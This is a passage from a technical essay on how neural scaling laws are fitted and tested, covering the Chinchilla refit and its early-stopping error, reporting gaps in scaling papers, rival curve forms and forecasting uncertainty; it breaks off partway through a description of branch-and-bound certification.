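A tempting shortcut is to take the logarithms of size and loss and fit a line, but this works only if E is zero. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla training runs and estimated E at 1.8172, A at 482.01 and α_N at 0.3478. If these values are exactly right and data are unlimited, the loss is 2.61 at 10^8 parameters and 1.98 at 10^10. A straight line through those two points has an exponent of 0.06:

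| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Loss from the straight line | Local slope of the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 0.106 |
| 10^9 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 0.057 |
| 10^10 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.028 |
| 10^12 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 0.006 |

At 10^12 parameters the line predicts a loss of 1.50, which is below the floor of 1.82 and therefore impossible under the formula.

The last column explains the error. The slope of the full loss on log-log axes, without its minus sign, is

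α_N·(L − E)/L

As the excess loss, L − E, becomes a smaller part of the total, the slope falls toward zero, even though α_N stays at 0.35. A straight-line fit therefore understates the exponent more as the loss approaches E.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out E can understate scaling exponents more than twofold in practice. For six models in the Pythia family, leaving it out changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and the mean squared error by almost ten. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 also comes from a formula without E, so it is not comparable with Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.35.

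Subtracting an estimate of E and fitting a line to the logarithm of the excess loss is not much safer. In the example, the fitted exponent is 0.32 if E is set 0.03 too low and 0.38 if it is set 0.03 too high. That error is equal to the standard error of E in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Taking logarithms also magnifies noise when the loss is close to E. An error of 0.01 in the measured loss is 1.3% of the excess at 10^8 parameters but 31% at 10^12.

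The floor also depends on the amount of training data. If every model trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term adds about 0.08 and the curve levels off at 1.89. A researcher who varies only model size therefore estimates E plus the data term.

### The usual fit

The standard recipe, from Hoffmann and colleagues, estimates all five numbers together:

1. For each training run, calculate the log residual, r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(measured loss). A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high.
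2. Convert each residual into a penalty, using the Huber loss defined below, and add up the penalties.
3. Choose a starting value for each of the five numbers, and let an optimizer adjust them until it can't reduce the total any further.
4. Repeat from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

The Huber loss grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones:

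H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ

H(r) = δ·(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold δ at 0.001, or 0.1% of the loss. Above this threshold the Huber loss grows linearly, which limits the influence of failed runs. With squared errors, a run whose loss is 70% above the curve would count about 11,000 times as much as one that misses by 0.5%, compared with about 120 times under the Huber loss.

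The optimizer, usually L-BFGS, is local, so it may stop at a minimum near its starting point that isn't the lowest. The error surface also tends to have long, narrow valleys, because the fitted parameters can compensate for one another. For a model with a billion parameters, for example, A = 482 with α_N = 0.348 gives the same size term as A = 1,422 with α_N = 0.40. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values for ln E, six each for ln A and ln B, and five for each exponent.

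Even a large grid of starting points does not guarantee the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei computed the true minimum penalty for four published sets of training runs by discarding regions of parameter values that provably can't contain the best fit. The standard recipe, with 3,125 starting points, ended with a penalty 2% to 180% above that minimum.

### What the fit assumes about noise

Each penalty corresponds to an assumption about errors. Minimizing the Huber loss H(r) is the same as maximum likelihood estimation if the residuals r have a density proportional to e^(−H(r)/s), where s is a constant. This density is shaped like a normal distribution for residuals smaller in absolute value than the loss's threshold δ, and has exponential tails beyond that.

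With δ at 0.001, most residuals fall in the exponential part. Besiroglu and colleagues' log-likelihood for their best fit corresponds to an average residual of about 0.5%, including errors from reading the data off a figure. That is five times δ, so the recipe comes close to minimizing the sum of absolute errors, as a median does, rather than the sum of squared errors, as a mean does.

The noise model also treats the runs as independent, with percentage errors about the same size at every scale and equally likely to be positive or negative. Real errors are often lopsided. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model) can only raise the loss above the best a model of that size could reach. If small models have better settings than large ones, or the reverse, the fitted exponent will be wrong however many runs there are.

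Researchers still use different settings. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sets δ at 0.05, which treats most ordinary residuals as squared errors, and starts the optimizer from random points. It also divides N and D by their geometric means before fitting, so A and B describe the size of each term in the middle of the data and change less when an exponent changes.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried Huber loss thresholds from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) and chose the one with the best R². This partly defeats the purpose of the Huber loss, because R² is based on squared errors and so tends to reward fits that follow the outliers. The study also excluded the runs with the least data, leaving 21, because their training had ended before the loss settled and including them made the fit unstable. But the data term is supposed to describe the loss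 from too little training, so excluding those runs also removes evidence about α_D.

### The Chinchilla interval

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways. For the uncertainty, they drew 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the resulting estimates:

| Method | Allocation exponent | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
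| Lowest loss at each budget, read from training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Best model size at each of nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Fitting the formula for L(N, D) | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The interval for the fitted formula is only 0.001 wide. It excludes the estimates from the other two methods and even the formula's own estimate, which is 0.4565 when calculated from the unrounded exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the formula's lower estimate partly to the Huber loss, which they thought treated runs with small budgets as outliers.

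Besiroglu and colleagues set out to repeat the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released the results of individual runs, but they had published a figure with a dot for each run. Its position gave the model size and computing budget, and its color gave the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the coordinates and colors from the figure's file, which recovered the loss to within about 0.01. They found 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses and very little data for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

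| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α_N | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α_D | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The 62% relative standard error of B comes from the trade-off between B and α_D. At 30 billion tokens, raising α_D by its standard error of 0.02 multiplies D^α_D by 1.62, so B has to rise by the same 62% to keep the term B/D^α_D unchanged.

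The new allocation exponent, 0.51 ± 0.02, agrees with the estimates from the other two methods. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original fit gives an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, while the new fit gives about 72 billion, close to the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues then asked how many training runs it would take to get an interval only 0.001 wide. Their own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the reported precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is about 600,000 runs (or about 500,000 with less rounding, which makes the ratio 46), while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

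The sampling method cannot explain the gap. If each 80% sample contained no repeats, the samples would overlap so much that the interval would be about half as wide as it should be, not one fiftieth as wide.

### What went wrong

The main cause was that the optimizer stopped too early. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original authors, confirmed that the code had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging does not move the minimum, but with 400 runs it makes every improvement 400 times smaller. An optimizer normally stops once its improvements fall below a fixed tolerance, so it can stop while the parameters are still far from their best values.

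The same fault produced the narrow interval. In each of the 100 repetitions, the parameters barely moved from their starting values, so the estimates were nearly identical. The interval mostly reflected where the optimizer had started rather than the uncertainty in the data.

The paper also introduced a separate error by rounding α_D to 0.28, when comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, rounding makes the data term about 13% too large (D^0.0049 is 1.13). This adds about 0.04, or roughly 2%, to the predicted loss, which is several times the typical residual.

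Besiroglu and colleagues measured the two errors separately, using the noise model implied by the Huber loss:

| Parameters | Log-likelihood on the 240 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 562 |
| Original, before rounding | 838 |
| New fit | 880 |

Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit, but correcting for it still leaves a difference of 42, far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10^(−16)). Early stopping was the more serious error for the allocation exponent, which was already 0.46 before rounding.

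The result is somewhat sensitive to the five omitted runs. Including them raises α_D to 0.452 and its standard error to 0.054. Besiroglu and colleagues still list the allocation exponent as 0.512, but the value calculated from their two exponents is 0.567. Both values are above the original estimate.

Later work supports the correction. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 240 runs and obtained almost identical parameters. When they predicted the loss with a small neural network instead, they got an allocation exponent of 0.48. The conclusion that model size and data should grow at similar rates therefore does not depend on the formula being exactly right.

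In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested whether errors in reading the colors had widened the interval. They used a figure that plots loss on an axis and decoded the exact positions of 115 dots from the file. Refitting the formula gave an allocation exponent of about 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide, so imprecise reading does not explain the wide interval.

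Sun and Xiao could reproduce the narrow interval by using a warm start, where each repetition begins from the best fit to the full data instead of being fitted independently. A warm start alone should not produce such a narrow interval, because an optimizer that runs to convergence will move from the old best fit to the new one. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their repetitions, and their interval was still about 0.05 wide. A warm start becomes a problem when the optimizer also stops early, because the parameters then stay close to the same starting point in every repetition. This explanation is consistent with Borgeaud's account.

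The safest approach is to repeat the entire fit for every sample, using the full set of starting points each time. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) does this for 1,000 random samples of its training runs. With Hoffmann and colleagues' grid of starting points, this would require 4.5 million optimizations, but each fits only five parameters, so the total compute is trivial compared with training the models.

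### What scaling papers leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues could find the errors only because the figure's file happened to contain the data. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many gave the details that a reader would need to repeat the work:

| Detail | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of how the models were trained | 40 |
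| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured results or saved models | 17 |

Most papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or computing operations. Many papers fitted straight lines to the logarithms of their data, and most did not meaningfully check the fitted law.

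*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), another survey, found similar gaps in code sharing. Of 45 papers that proposed scaling laws, about 64% did not share their training code and 60% their analysis code.

### How much the choices matter

Li and colleagues also refitted scaling laws themselves, changing one choice at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla runs, a published set of models with up to 901 million parameters, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Not every test used all three sets:

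| Choice | Effect on the fitted law |
|---|---|
| Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter | The recommended ratio for large budgets is below 18 |
| Using only runs with at least 22 tokens per parameter | The recommended ratio for large budgets is above 22 |
| Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters | A large shift in the recommended ratio |
| Using one learning rate for all models | Large changes, depending on the rate |
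| Leaving embedding parameters out of N | A large change in the published set of models |
| Leaving embedding parameters out of the computing cost | Almost no change |
| Replacing the Huber loss with another penalty | Smaller changes, but still a wide range of recommendations |
| Changing the optimizer | Often little change, but large changes in some cases |

(Embedding parameters are those that convert tokens into numbers at the start of the network.)

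The results for tokens per parameter are especially worrying because a researcher who trains models only near a ratio they already believe in may get that ratio back. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitting each restricted set of runs gave a recommended ratio on the same side of 20 as the runs themselves.

Whether embedding parameters are counted can also reverse a conclusion. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained small two-layer models, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate when embeddings were counted. When they were excluded, the allocation exponent was 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

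The optimizer's starting point also mattered. When Li and colleagues started it from Hoffmann and colleagues' published parameters, it returned almost exactly those parameters for the Chinchilla runs, even though the full grid found a better fit. A researcher who checked a published law this way could easily conclude that it was correct.

These refits are good evidence that scaling laws are fragile, but less useful for deciding which choices are best. Li and colleagues often describe a fit by how close it comes to Hoffmann and colleagues' law, and they did not otherwise test whether their fits were correct. Agreement with an earlier law is weak evidence of accuracy, particularly when that law's parameters came from an optimizer that stopped too early.

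One of Li and colleagues' results may come from a mistake. When they used Kaplan and colleagues' formula for L(N, D), the optimal amount of data was always a single data point, which is absurd. They suggest that missing details in the original paper may be partly responsible. But they print the formula with its fractions upside down, as N/N_c and D/D_c instead of N_c/N and D_c/D. With a positive exponent, the loss then rises as data are added, so the best amount of data is the smallest possible. If their code contains the same inversion, that would explain the result.

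### A reporting checklist

Li and colleagues propose a checklist of questions that a scaling paper should answer. In condensed form:

- **Formula:** What is the equation, and which variables and unknown parameters does it contain? Where does it come from, and what does it assume about how the variables interact?
- **Training:** How many models are there, of what sizes, and on how much data? Which data, and do any of them repeat? How do the researchers count parameters, tokens and computing cost? How do they choose the learning rate and other settings, and do these change with scale? Is the code public?
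- **Measurement:** Which metric and test data do the researchers use? How many checkpoints (saved stages of training) from each model enter the fit? Do they smooth, interpolate or otherwise change the results? Are the checkpoints public?
- **Fitting:** What are the penalty, the optimizer, its settings and its starting points? Which runs do the researchers leave out? How do they check the law, for example with confidence intervals or predictions for larger models?

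They cautiously advise researchers to train models over a wide range of tokens per parameter, search many starting points and, where possible, fit fewer parameters at a time. They also recommend using one learning rate, or setting it by a fixed formula, because searching for the best rate at each size made their fits less stable.

Using one learning rate for every model size could bias a fit even if the fit is stable. The best rate for Li and colleagues' smallest models was four times the best rate for their largest, so using the large models' rate throughout would raise the small models' losses and make the curve too steep. A formula that lowers the rate as models grow avoids some of this problem.

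The checklist would have exposed only some of the problems with the Chinchilla fit. A full answer about the optimizer's settings might have revealed the averaging, but the checklist doesn't cover unrounded parameters or the loss of each run. A table of every model's size, token count and loss would take up a page or two, and would have let any reader repeat the fit without inferring losses from the colors of dots in a plot.

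## Testing whether a scaling curve is a power law

Even a perfect optimizer only finds the best-fitting parameters for a given formula. To judge whether a power law is the right formula, researchers have to fit other curves to the same training runs and, ideally, check which curve best predicts the results of larger runs.

### The rival curves

These are common candidates for how a loss or error L falls as scale x grows, where x can be parameters, training tokens or labeled examples:

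| Curve | Formula for L | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | A·x^(−k) | Straight on log-log axes |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·x^(−k) | Levels off at E |
| Exponential | E + A·e^(−cx) | Most of the drop happens within a factor of about 20 in x |
| Logarithmic | a − b·ln x | Falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase, eventually below zero |
| Saturating (Hill function) | E + (L₀ − E)·x₀/(x + x₀) | Starts at L₀ and is halfway to E at x₀ |
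| Smoothly broken power law | A·(x_c/x)^(k₂)·(1 + x_c/x)^(k₁ − k₂) | Exponent k₁ far below x_c, k₂ far above it |

A power law with a floor turns into a logarithmic curve as k approaches zero, A grows and the floor E becomes very negative. If E is unrestricted, the power law can therefore fit any data at least as well as a logarithm. A better fit is evidence for the power law over the logarithm only if it remains better after a penalty for the extra parameter, or if E was required to be at least zero.

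The Hill function is also close to a power law, because far above x₀ its distance from the floor shrinks as 1/x.

### Comparing the errors

A likelihood comparison needs a noise model. The simplest assumes that the n measured losses scatter independently around the curve, with normal errors of equal size. The log-likelihood ratio of two fitted curves is then

R = (n/2)·ln(MSE₂/MSE₁)

where MSE is a curve's mean squared error. With seven measurements, an MSE five times lower gives R = 5.6, or odds of about 280 to 1. Those odds are only as good as the noise model, which fails if both curves are wrong and most of the error is systematic. (Vuong's test can attach a p-value to R, but its normal approximation is unreliable with so few points.)

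The usual AIC is too lenient in small samples. The corrected version is

AICc = n·ln(MSE) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where k is here the number of fitted parameters. With seven points, the penalty is 7 for two parameters, 14 for three and 28 for four. A third parameter therefore has to cut the MSE by a factor of 2.7 to pay for itself, and a fourth by a further factor of 7.4.

The pattern of the residuals can show how a formula fails. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a curve relating loss to model size for the Chinchilla runs. If a straight line on log-log axes is fitted to that curve at five model sizes between 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, the line is about 2% too low at both ends and 2% too high in the middle. Random noise would mix positive and negative residuals instead of grouping them by model size.

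That line has an R² of 0.965 despite having the wrong shape. A line fitted to five model sizes between 10^8 and 10^9 parameters has an R² of 0.99, yet it predicts a loss of about 1.25 at 10^12 parameters, far below the floor of 1.82. An R² above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence for a power law. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² above 0.99 for a power law relating the number of reinforcement-learning steps a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on logic puzzles to the depth of the required proof. The exponent ranged from 1.05 to 2.60, depending on how rich the logic was. Over a limited range of depths, the sum of a linear and a squared term could look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2.

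Predicting held-out runs is a stricter test, but it tests a forecast only if researchers hold out the largest runs. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the standard formula for L(N, D) to a random 80% of the recovered Chinchilla runs and predicted the other 20%, repeating this for 20 random splits. A small neural network and a kernel regression, neither of which assumes a power law, had almost half the formula's squared error, so the formula is not exactly right even within the range of the data. Most runs in a random 20% lie between others of similar size, so these splits test only interpolation.

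### Power laws against exponentials

Barkeshli and colleagues compared power-law and exponential fits on many scaling curves. They trained small transformers, mostly with two layers, on sequences of increasing complexity. The simplest were random walks on a graph, in which each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbor. Others came from a table of how often one word follows another, from small language models, and from real web text. For each combination of model size and data, they tried 14 learning rates with three random starts each and kept the lowest loss. They then varied model size and data one at a time.

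Both curves had a floor and three parameters. As model size varied, the power law's MSE was 5 to 100 times lower than the other curve's, with one exception. For the data curves, the stated range is 50 to 100, but the averages printed for individual experiments imply ratios from about 6 to 390. The smallest was for four-layer models trained on real text.

The exponential is a weak alternative to test against because it completes most of its fall within little more than one decade of scale, so almost any curve that keeps falling over several decades will fit better. Suppose the true curve is logarithmic and is measured at seven sizes over three decades. The best exponential has an R² of 0.93, while a power law with an unrestricted floor fits almost perfectly, even though the true curve has no positive exponent and no floor. The comparison rules out early exponential saturation, but the study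 did not test a logarithm or a broken power law.

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted parameters also depended on which part of each curve they included. This happened in nearly all cases, including the Chinchilla data, and they warn that their bootstrap intervals don't account for this dependence. When they fitted a separate data curve for each Chinchilla model size, the exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. The standard formula requires a single exponent for all sizes, but some of the spread must be noise because there were so few runs per size.

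### A broken power law in materials science

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, tested a stronger set of rivals. Their networks predict how a metal responds to light from the arrangement of its atoms. They computed this response for 201,361 metals and trained networks of about 10 million parameters on seven subsets, doubling from 2,500 to 160,000 metals. Each loss was the average of three training runs. Two of the networks used the distances between pairs of atoms and differed in how they passed information between them, while a third also used angles. These are the AICc scores, where lower is better:

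| Network | Power law | Power law with a floor | Broken power law, A fixed at 1 | Broken power law, A free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, version 1 | −36.2 | −29.2 | −57.7 | −49.9 |
| Pairs, version 2 | −34.9 | −27.9 | −44.9 | −38.7 |
| Pairs and angles | −39.9 | −32.9 | −57.7 | −48.5 |

Adding a floor made every score exactly 7 points worse, which is the penalty for a third parameter, so the floor did not improve the fit. Judging by the scores, adding a break lowered the MSE by factors of 11 to 59. (The AIC formula in the paper seems to be misprinted, but the scores match the standard one.) A stricter version of AICc, which also counts the noise variance as a parameter, would shrink the broken power law's lead from 10–22 points to 3–15.

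The exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 in small datasets to 0.38–0.42 in large ones, with the break at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 metals. The paper takes the term "broken neural scaling laws" from Caballero and colleagues, who had reported changes of slope, leveling off and unexpected steepening in other fields.

The higher exponent is partly an extrapolation. In the fitted formula, the transition spans about a factor of 100 in dataset size, but the data cover only a factor of 64. For the first network, the slope of the fitted curve reaches only about 0.35 at the largest dataset, below the exponent of 0.42. The cause of the break is also uncertain. Every network made 500 passes through its data, so the largest dataset also came with 64 times as many training steps as the smallest, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

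A researcher who had stopped at a smaller dataset would have missed the break. On the first network's curve, a power law through the losses at 2,500 and 20,000 metals overestimates the loss at 160,000 by about a quarter. When Großmann and colleagues varied network size together with the amount of data, the smallest networks leveled off at around 40,000 metals, those with about a million parameters followed a simple power law, and only larger ones showed the break.

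When Großmann and colleagues varied network size and kept the data fixed at 20,000 metals, a power law with a floor scored best for two of the three networks. A broken power law scored 1.4 points better for the third, but they used the power law with a floor for all three to keep the results comparable. The floor probably reflects the limited data, because they no longer needed it once they fitted size and data together.

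### Scores on tasks

Curves for task scores are harder to test than curves for loss, because a score has a ceiling and often a floor set by guessing. The choice of score can also hide a power law. Suppose a model's loss per token on a set of answers halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If all questions are equally hard, the chance of a correct one-token answer rises from 37% to 61%, 78%, 88% and 94%. For a 20-token answer, it rises from practically zero to 0.005%, 0.7%, 8% and 29%. Accuracy on the longer answers seems to rise suddenly, although its negative logarithm follows an exact power law.

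Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied the scores of probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations to detect things like harmful requests or false statements. They built six datasets of up to a million labeled examples, in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe error is the chance that a probe scores a random negative example above a random positive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

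With a million labels, the error for detecting false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. A power law with an exponent of 0.22 fitted the family's seven models with an R² of 0.94. Wu and Wei compared several functions for how the error falls from 0.5 to each model's floor as the number of labels increases. Among the four with one parameter per model, the Hill function fitted best in nine of ten settings and an exponential fitted best in the other. The median error of the fit was 0.018 for the Hill function, 0.030 for the exponential, 0.034 for a hyperbolic tangent and 0.068 for a logarithm.

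The Hill function approaches a power law with an exponent of 1, so this result is not really evidence against power laws. A version with a free exponent had a median error of only 0.010. When all model sizes shared one exponent, its best value on two of the six tasks was about 0.4, and using that value instead of 1 cut the error by more than two thirds. The 1/x approach to the floor was therefore clearly wrong for those two tasks.

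The strongest evidence for the power law in model size is its accuracy in predicting the errors of larger models. Wu and Wei fitted it to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and made 22 predictions of the errors for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. The power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of cases, compared with 14% for a logarithmic curve and 23% for assuming no change from the largest fitted model. The predictions share models and data, so the 45-point lead over "no change" has a wide 95% interval, from 9 to 77 points. The advantage was smaller when the task was to predict only the next model size.

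A curve that extrapolates to larger models may still fail for models trained differently. Wu and Wei took a law fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models and applied it to versions further trained to follow instructions. The law overestimated the error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average.

### Narrow ranges

A bending curve looks straight if the range is narrow enough. On log-log axes, the largest gap between a gently bending curve and the straight line joining its ends is about

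(change in slope)·ln(range)/8

For the Chinchilla size curve, the slope falls from 0.106 to 0.028 between 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, so the gap is 0.078·4.6/8, or about 4.5%. Between 10^8 and 10^9, the gap is 1.4%. If the curvature is constant, halving the number of decades divides the gap by four, so it soon becomes too small to distinguish from noise.

A narrow range also makes the exponent unreliable. Wu and Wei refitted the error for false statements to every run of neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes:

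| Models in the fit | Largest size divided by smallest | Exponents found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 9.5 to 15 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 21 to 30 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| 6 | 47 to 66 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |

The exponent stabilized only once the range reached about a factor of ten. Some model families in the study cover a smaller range, so part of the difference between their exponents may be noise.

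### The gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues estimated an allocation exponent of 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a value near 0.5. This well-known disagreement is partly due to the range of model sizes studied. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which make up most of a very small model but almost none of a large one.

The two-layer models of Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate how this bends the curve. Such a model with layers of width w has about 24w² non-embedding parameters and, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 50,257w embedding parameters. As the width increases from 64 to 2,048, the non-embedding count grows 1,024-fold but the total grows only about 61-fold, so the non-embedding count grows roughly as the 1.7 power of the total over this range.

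If the best total model size grows with computing power C as C^0.48, the best non-embedding size grows as about C^0.8. If C also excludes the embeddings, the exponent is about 0.6. Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings. This matches Kaplan and colleagues' value less closely than it seems to, because Barkeshli and colleagues' exponents for size and data, 0.742 and 0.386, add up to 1.13 when they should add up to about 1.

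The higher exponent cannot hold as models grow. In a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, the same vocabulary accounts for less than 1% of the parameters, so counting parameters with or without embeddings gives nearly the same exponent. Fitting a power law to non-embedding parameters in small models fits a straight line to part of a curve, and extrapolating that line gives model sizes that are too large.

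According to Barkeshli and colleagues, two earlier studies, one by Pearce and Song and the other by Porian and colleagues, had already traced a major part of the gap to embeddings. Those studies also found that other factors contributed, including the schedule for changing the learning rate during training. Because the two-layer experiments reproduced both exponents with that schedule unchanged, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that it matters more in deeper models.

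The allocation exponent can also differ from 0.5. The same researchers got about 0.42 with a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, though only in small models with short contexts.

### Exponents predicted by theory

A theory that predicts an exponent without fitting the loss curve can provide stronger evidence than another good fit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how loss falls with training data from two properties of text:

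1. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, random noise in an estimated correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls toward its limit as n^(−γ).
4. Substituting the distance from step 2 for n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

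The last step assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach, so more data helps mainly by extending that reach. The predicted data exponent is then γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β from token counts and γ from the losses of well-trained models at different context lengths. They then trained models on growing samples of two collections, simple AI-written stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText):

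| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured, first 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The theory correctly predicts a lower exponent for WikiText, which a researcher could not have guessed from a general belief in power laws. But the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downward as the fit includes more data. With 12 points, its 95% interval is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. The fits to the loss curves leave out the irreducible loss, and a nonzero irreducible loss would produce this kind of drift. The estimates of γ seem to leave it out too, so the prediction and the measurement may share an error.

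The measured ranges are also short. The central estimate of γ for WikiText uses contexts of one to three tokens, and the largest training sets let the models use only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds for today's much larger datasets and contexts.

The theory does not explain why power laws appear, since it derives one from two others. Loss curves can also follow a power law without any power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks over graphs whose connections and step probabilities follow no power law, and a power law still fit the loss curves much better than an exponential did. Counting the steps would give a data exponent of 1 in that setting, but the transformers' exponents averaged about 0.75. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the power law in model size might disappear if researchers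 could find the best training method for each size, because small models often fail to learn things they could represent.

The theory can be tested on WikiText, where correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If γ stays the same, the exponent of the loss curve should also change once the training set is large enough for models to use these longer distances.

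## How fitting errors change forecasts and training budgets

Developers use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a larger model and decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. A loss forecast can be far off even when the formula is right and the fit is excellent. Small errors matter less when dividing the budget, but a popular shortcut for estimating the division is biased even on perfect data.

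### Different parameters, nearly the same fit

Take two curves of the same form, where C is computing power in multiples of the smallest training run:

L = 1.80 + 1.20·C^(−0.20)

L = 1.70 + 1.30·C^(−0.17)

The second has a lower floor but approaches it more slowly:

| C | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
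| 300,000 | 1.90 | 1.85 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.9% up to C = 1,000. If a researcher trained ten models over that range, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with random errors of 1% in the loss, the wrong curve would fit better about one time in six. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the first curve predicts a loss that the second reaches with 4.4 times less compute. The second curve reaches a target loss of 1.80 at C = 3.6 million, but the first never reaches it.

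The gap is much larger in compute than in loss because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. Real scaling laws are similarly flat. On the curve Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs, lowering the loss by 1% at Chinchilla's budget takes about twice as much compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei found a more extreme case, a 74.6-fold gap, in synthetic data. They generated ten losses over four orders of magnitude of compute, with 2% noise, and fitted a power law with a floor. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the losses predicted by fits within 1% of the best possible penalty ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

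That example uses data designed to be ambiguous, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The data also came from two power laws joined together, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, rather than from the fitted formula. The true curve gives a loss of 0.045 at the target scale, so every near-optimal fit overestimated the loss by a factor of at least 2.6.

On real data, the ambiguity is partly due to poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the standard recipe on four published sets of training runs (Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and a set from Apple). For each set, they searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as the recipe's. At 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

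The recipe's own penalty was 2% to 180% above the true minimum, so a fit that did "at least as well" could still be far from the best. With about 100 runs, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would include only fits within a few percent of the minimum. A band that includes fits up to 2% above the minimum therefore mostly reflects real ambiguity in the data, while one that extends to 180% includes many fits that a better optimizer would have ruled out. More starting points usually narrowed the bands, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the recipe's 3,125.

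### Certifying a fit and a forecast

Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound to prove how close a fit is to the best possible one:

1. Rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises every predicted loss. They do this by replacing each exponent α with e^(−α), and each coefficient with the size of its term at the smallest scale in the data.
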